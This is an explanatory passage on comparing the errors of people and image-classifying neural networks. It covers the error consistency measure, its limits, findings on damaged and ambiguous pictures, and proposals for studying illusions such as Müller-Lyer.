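Specially designed pictures reveal differences between people and networks but exaggerate how often those differences occur. Damaged photographs allow a more ordinary comparison, provided that researchers check which pictures each gets wrong as well as how many. A person and a network could each get 80 per cent of a set right and fail on completely different pictures.

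Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced a measure called error consistency for this purpose. It compares how often two observers are both right or both wrong with how often this would happen by chance. If their accuracies are p₁ and p₂, then

expected agreement = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

error consistency = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

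An error consistency of 1 means that a person and a network fail on exactly the same pictures, and 0 means that they agree no more than chance would predict. In one set of silhouettes, people were right 75 per cent of the time on average and networks 54 per cent, so chance agreement would be 0.75 × 0.54 + 0.25 × 0.46 = 0.52. If a person and a network were both right or both wrong on 60 per cent of the pictures, their error consistency would be (0.60 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or about 0.17.

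Unequal accuracy also limits the score, as *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026) notes. In this example the observers must differ on at least 21 per cent of the pictures, so their error consistency can't exceed about 0.56. The measure also ignores which wrong answer each observer gives. If a person calls a blurred dog a cat and a network calls it a teapot, the measure counts these as the same error.

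On pictures that combined one object's shape with another's texture, such as the cat in elephant skin, error consistency averaged 0.331 between two people but only 0.068 between a person and ResNet-50. CORnet-S, a network modelled on the brain, did no better with people, at 0.066, but its consistency with ResNet-50 was 0.711. The two networks had apparently learned very similar ways of classifying images, which differed from people's. The gap between people and networks was smaller for silhouettes.

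Those networks are now old, but later studies have also found a gap between networks and people. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) reanalysed a comparison of people with 52 networks and found that people still agreed more with one another than with the networks. The ranking of the networks was much less certain, because their margins of error overlapped. *LAION-C* (2025) used new kinds of image damage to test models trained on vast numbers of web pictures, and reported error consistencies with people of 0.15 to 0.45. In *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), models that were more accurate on silhouettes did not necessarily agree more with people's most common answers.

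### Difficulty and false leads

Different kinds of image damage are hard to compare, because a slight blur may have no obvious equivalent in noise. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, used human performance as the common scale. They measured how much each of 65 combinations of damage and severity reduced people's accuracy, then sorted them into four levels of difficulty. At the hardest level, people did no better than guessing.

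People's patterns of confusion depended more on how difficult the pictures were than on the kind of damage, such as blur or noise. On a standard measure of the difference between groups, difficulty had an effect of about 0.60 and the kind of damage 0.16. So people's errors on slightly blurred pictures could resemble their errors on slightly noisy pictures more than their errors on badly blurred ones. This may be partly because people make few mistakes on easy pictures, which leaves little room for the patterns to differ. Only four people saw each combination of damage and difficulty, but the result counts against classifying human errors by the kind of damage.

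Xu and colleagues also measured how often two observers gave the same wrong label when both were wrong. Mild damage sometimes created what they call a "false lead", a resemblance to another object that misled several people in the same way. Some false leads misled models too. Agreement on a wrong label is better evidence of a common error than error consistency, which doesn't require the answers to match.

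No model agreed with people nearly as much as people agreed with each other. Vision-language models came closest overall, although the ones tested, such as CLIP and BLIP, are not recent. Convolutional networks agreed with people more than vision transformers did on mildly damaged pictures, but less on severely damaged ones. A model that makes humanlike errors in light fog may therefore not make them in thick fog.

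Errors can also be asymmetric. An observer might often call dogs cats but seldom call cats dogs. *Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry* (Caglar, Mediano and Lin, 2026) measured this asymmetry in how people and networks labelled damaged pictures from 16 categories. People showed it in 71 per cent of the possible pairs of categories and networks in 54 per cent, but where it occurred, it was on average more than three times as large for networks. The networks tended to give the same few labels to damaged pictures of many kinds of object.

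Two kinds of training on damaged pictures made the networks' imbalances at least as small as people's. They also spread the imbalances across somewhat more pairs than in ordinary networks, but only to 50 and 58 per cent, well below the human figure. People's imbalances might be spread more widely partly because of lapses of attention, since an occasional random answer would create many slight imbalances. The networks' strong preference for a few labels is harder to explain this way. Even when a person and a network both get a picture wrong, the network's answer may depend more on this preference than on what the picture resembles.

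### Where the errors coincide

The clearest overlap is among Gregory's ambiguities, specifically pictures that have lost information. Blur can remove the details that distinguish one animal from another and leave a resemblance that misleads both people and models. But we learn least from this agreement about how either of them works, because any sensible observer will choose the wrong animal if the remaining evidence favours it, as with the Ames room.

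There is less data on pictures with two good readings. Small hints can push both people and models towards the duck or the rabbit. *Probing Human-Machine Perceptual Alignment with Semantically Ambiguous Images* (2026) compares people and models on generated pictures that fall between a duck and a rabbit, with 300 judgements from each participant, and on others between an elephant and a rabbit. A choice between two labels can show where an observer's answer changes along such a series, but not whether the observer noticed the second animal.

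For distortions, some networks that repair photographs misjudge brightness in the same direction as people, but the results for length are too unreliable to compare. The perturbation experiments add little evidence about distortions because participants chose a category rather than judging size or shade. A perturbation could in principle make both people and networks slightly overestimate the length of a line, but none of these studies tested that.

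In fictions, people and networks respond to some of the same features, such as the stitching on the supposed baseball. People can use those features to guess a label, but there is no good evidence that they see the object. False faces in clouds are a more promising case, since people see them spontaneously and face detectors mostly miss them. People and models have hardly been compared on paradoxes. Models often fail to detect that a figure is impossible, but none of these studies checked whether models' depth judgments contradict each other in the same way people's do.

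Error consistency can't fill these gaps, because it requires pictures that people sometimes judge correctly, which makes it poorly suited to classic illusions. Suppose that people misjudge every Müller-Lyer figure in a set and that a model misjudges 90 per cent of them. The two agree on 90 per cent of the figures, but given these accuracies they would agree that often by chance, so their error consistency is zero.

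For illusions that fool nearly everyone, researchers would have to measure the size of the error. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, they could vary the angle and length of the fins, record how far each person's and each model's estimate departs from the line's true length, and check whether the same figures produce the largest errors in both. They would again judge the agreement between models and people against the agreement between people. They could compare Gregory's classes directly if they made similar measurements for brightness, the strength of an illusory edge, and how often a person or model gives contradictory judgments of depth.
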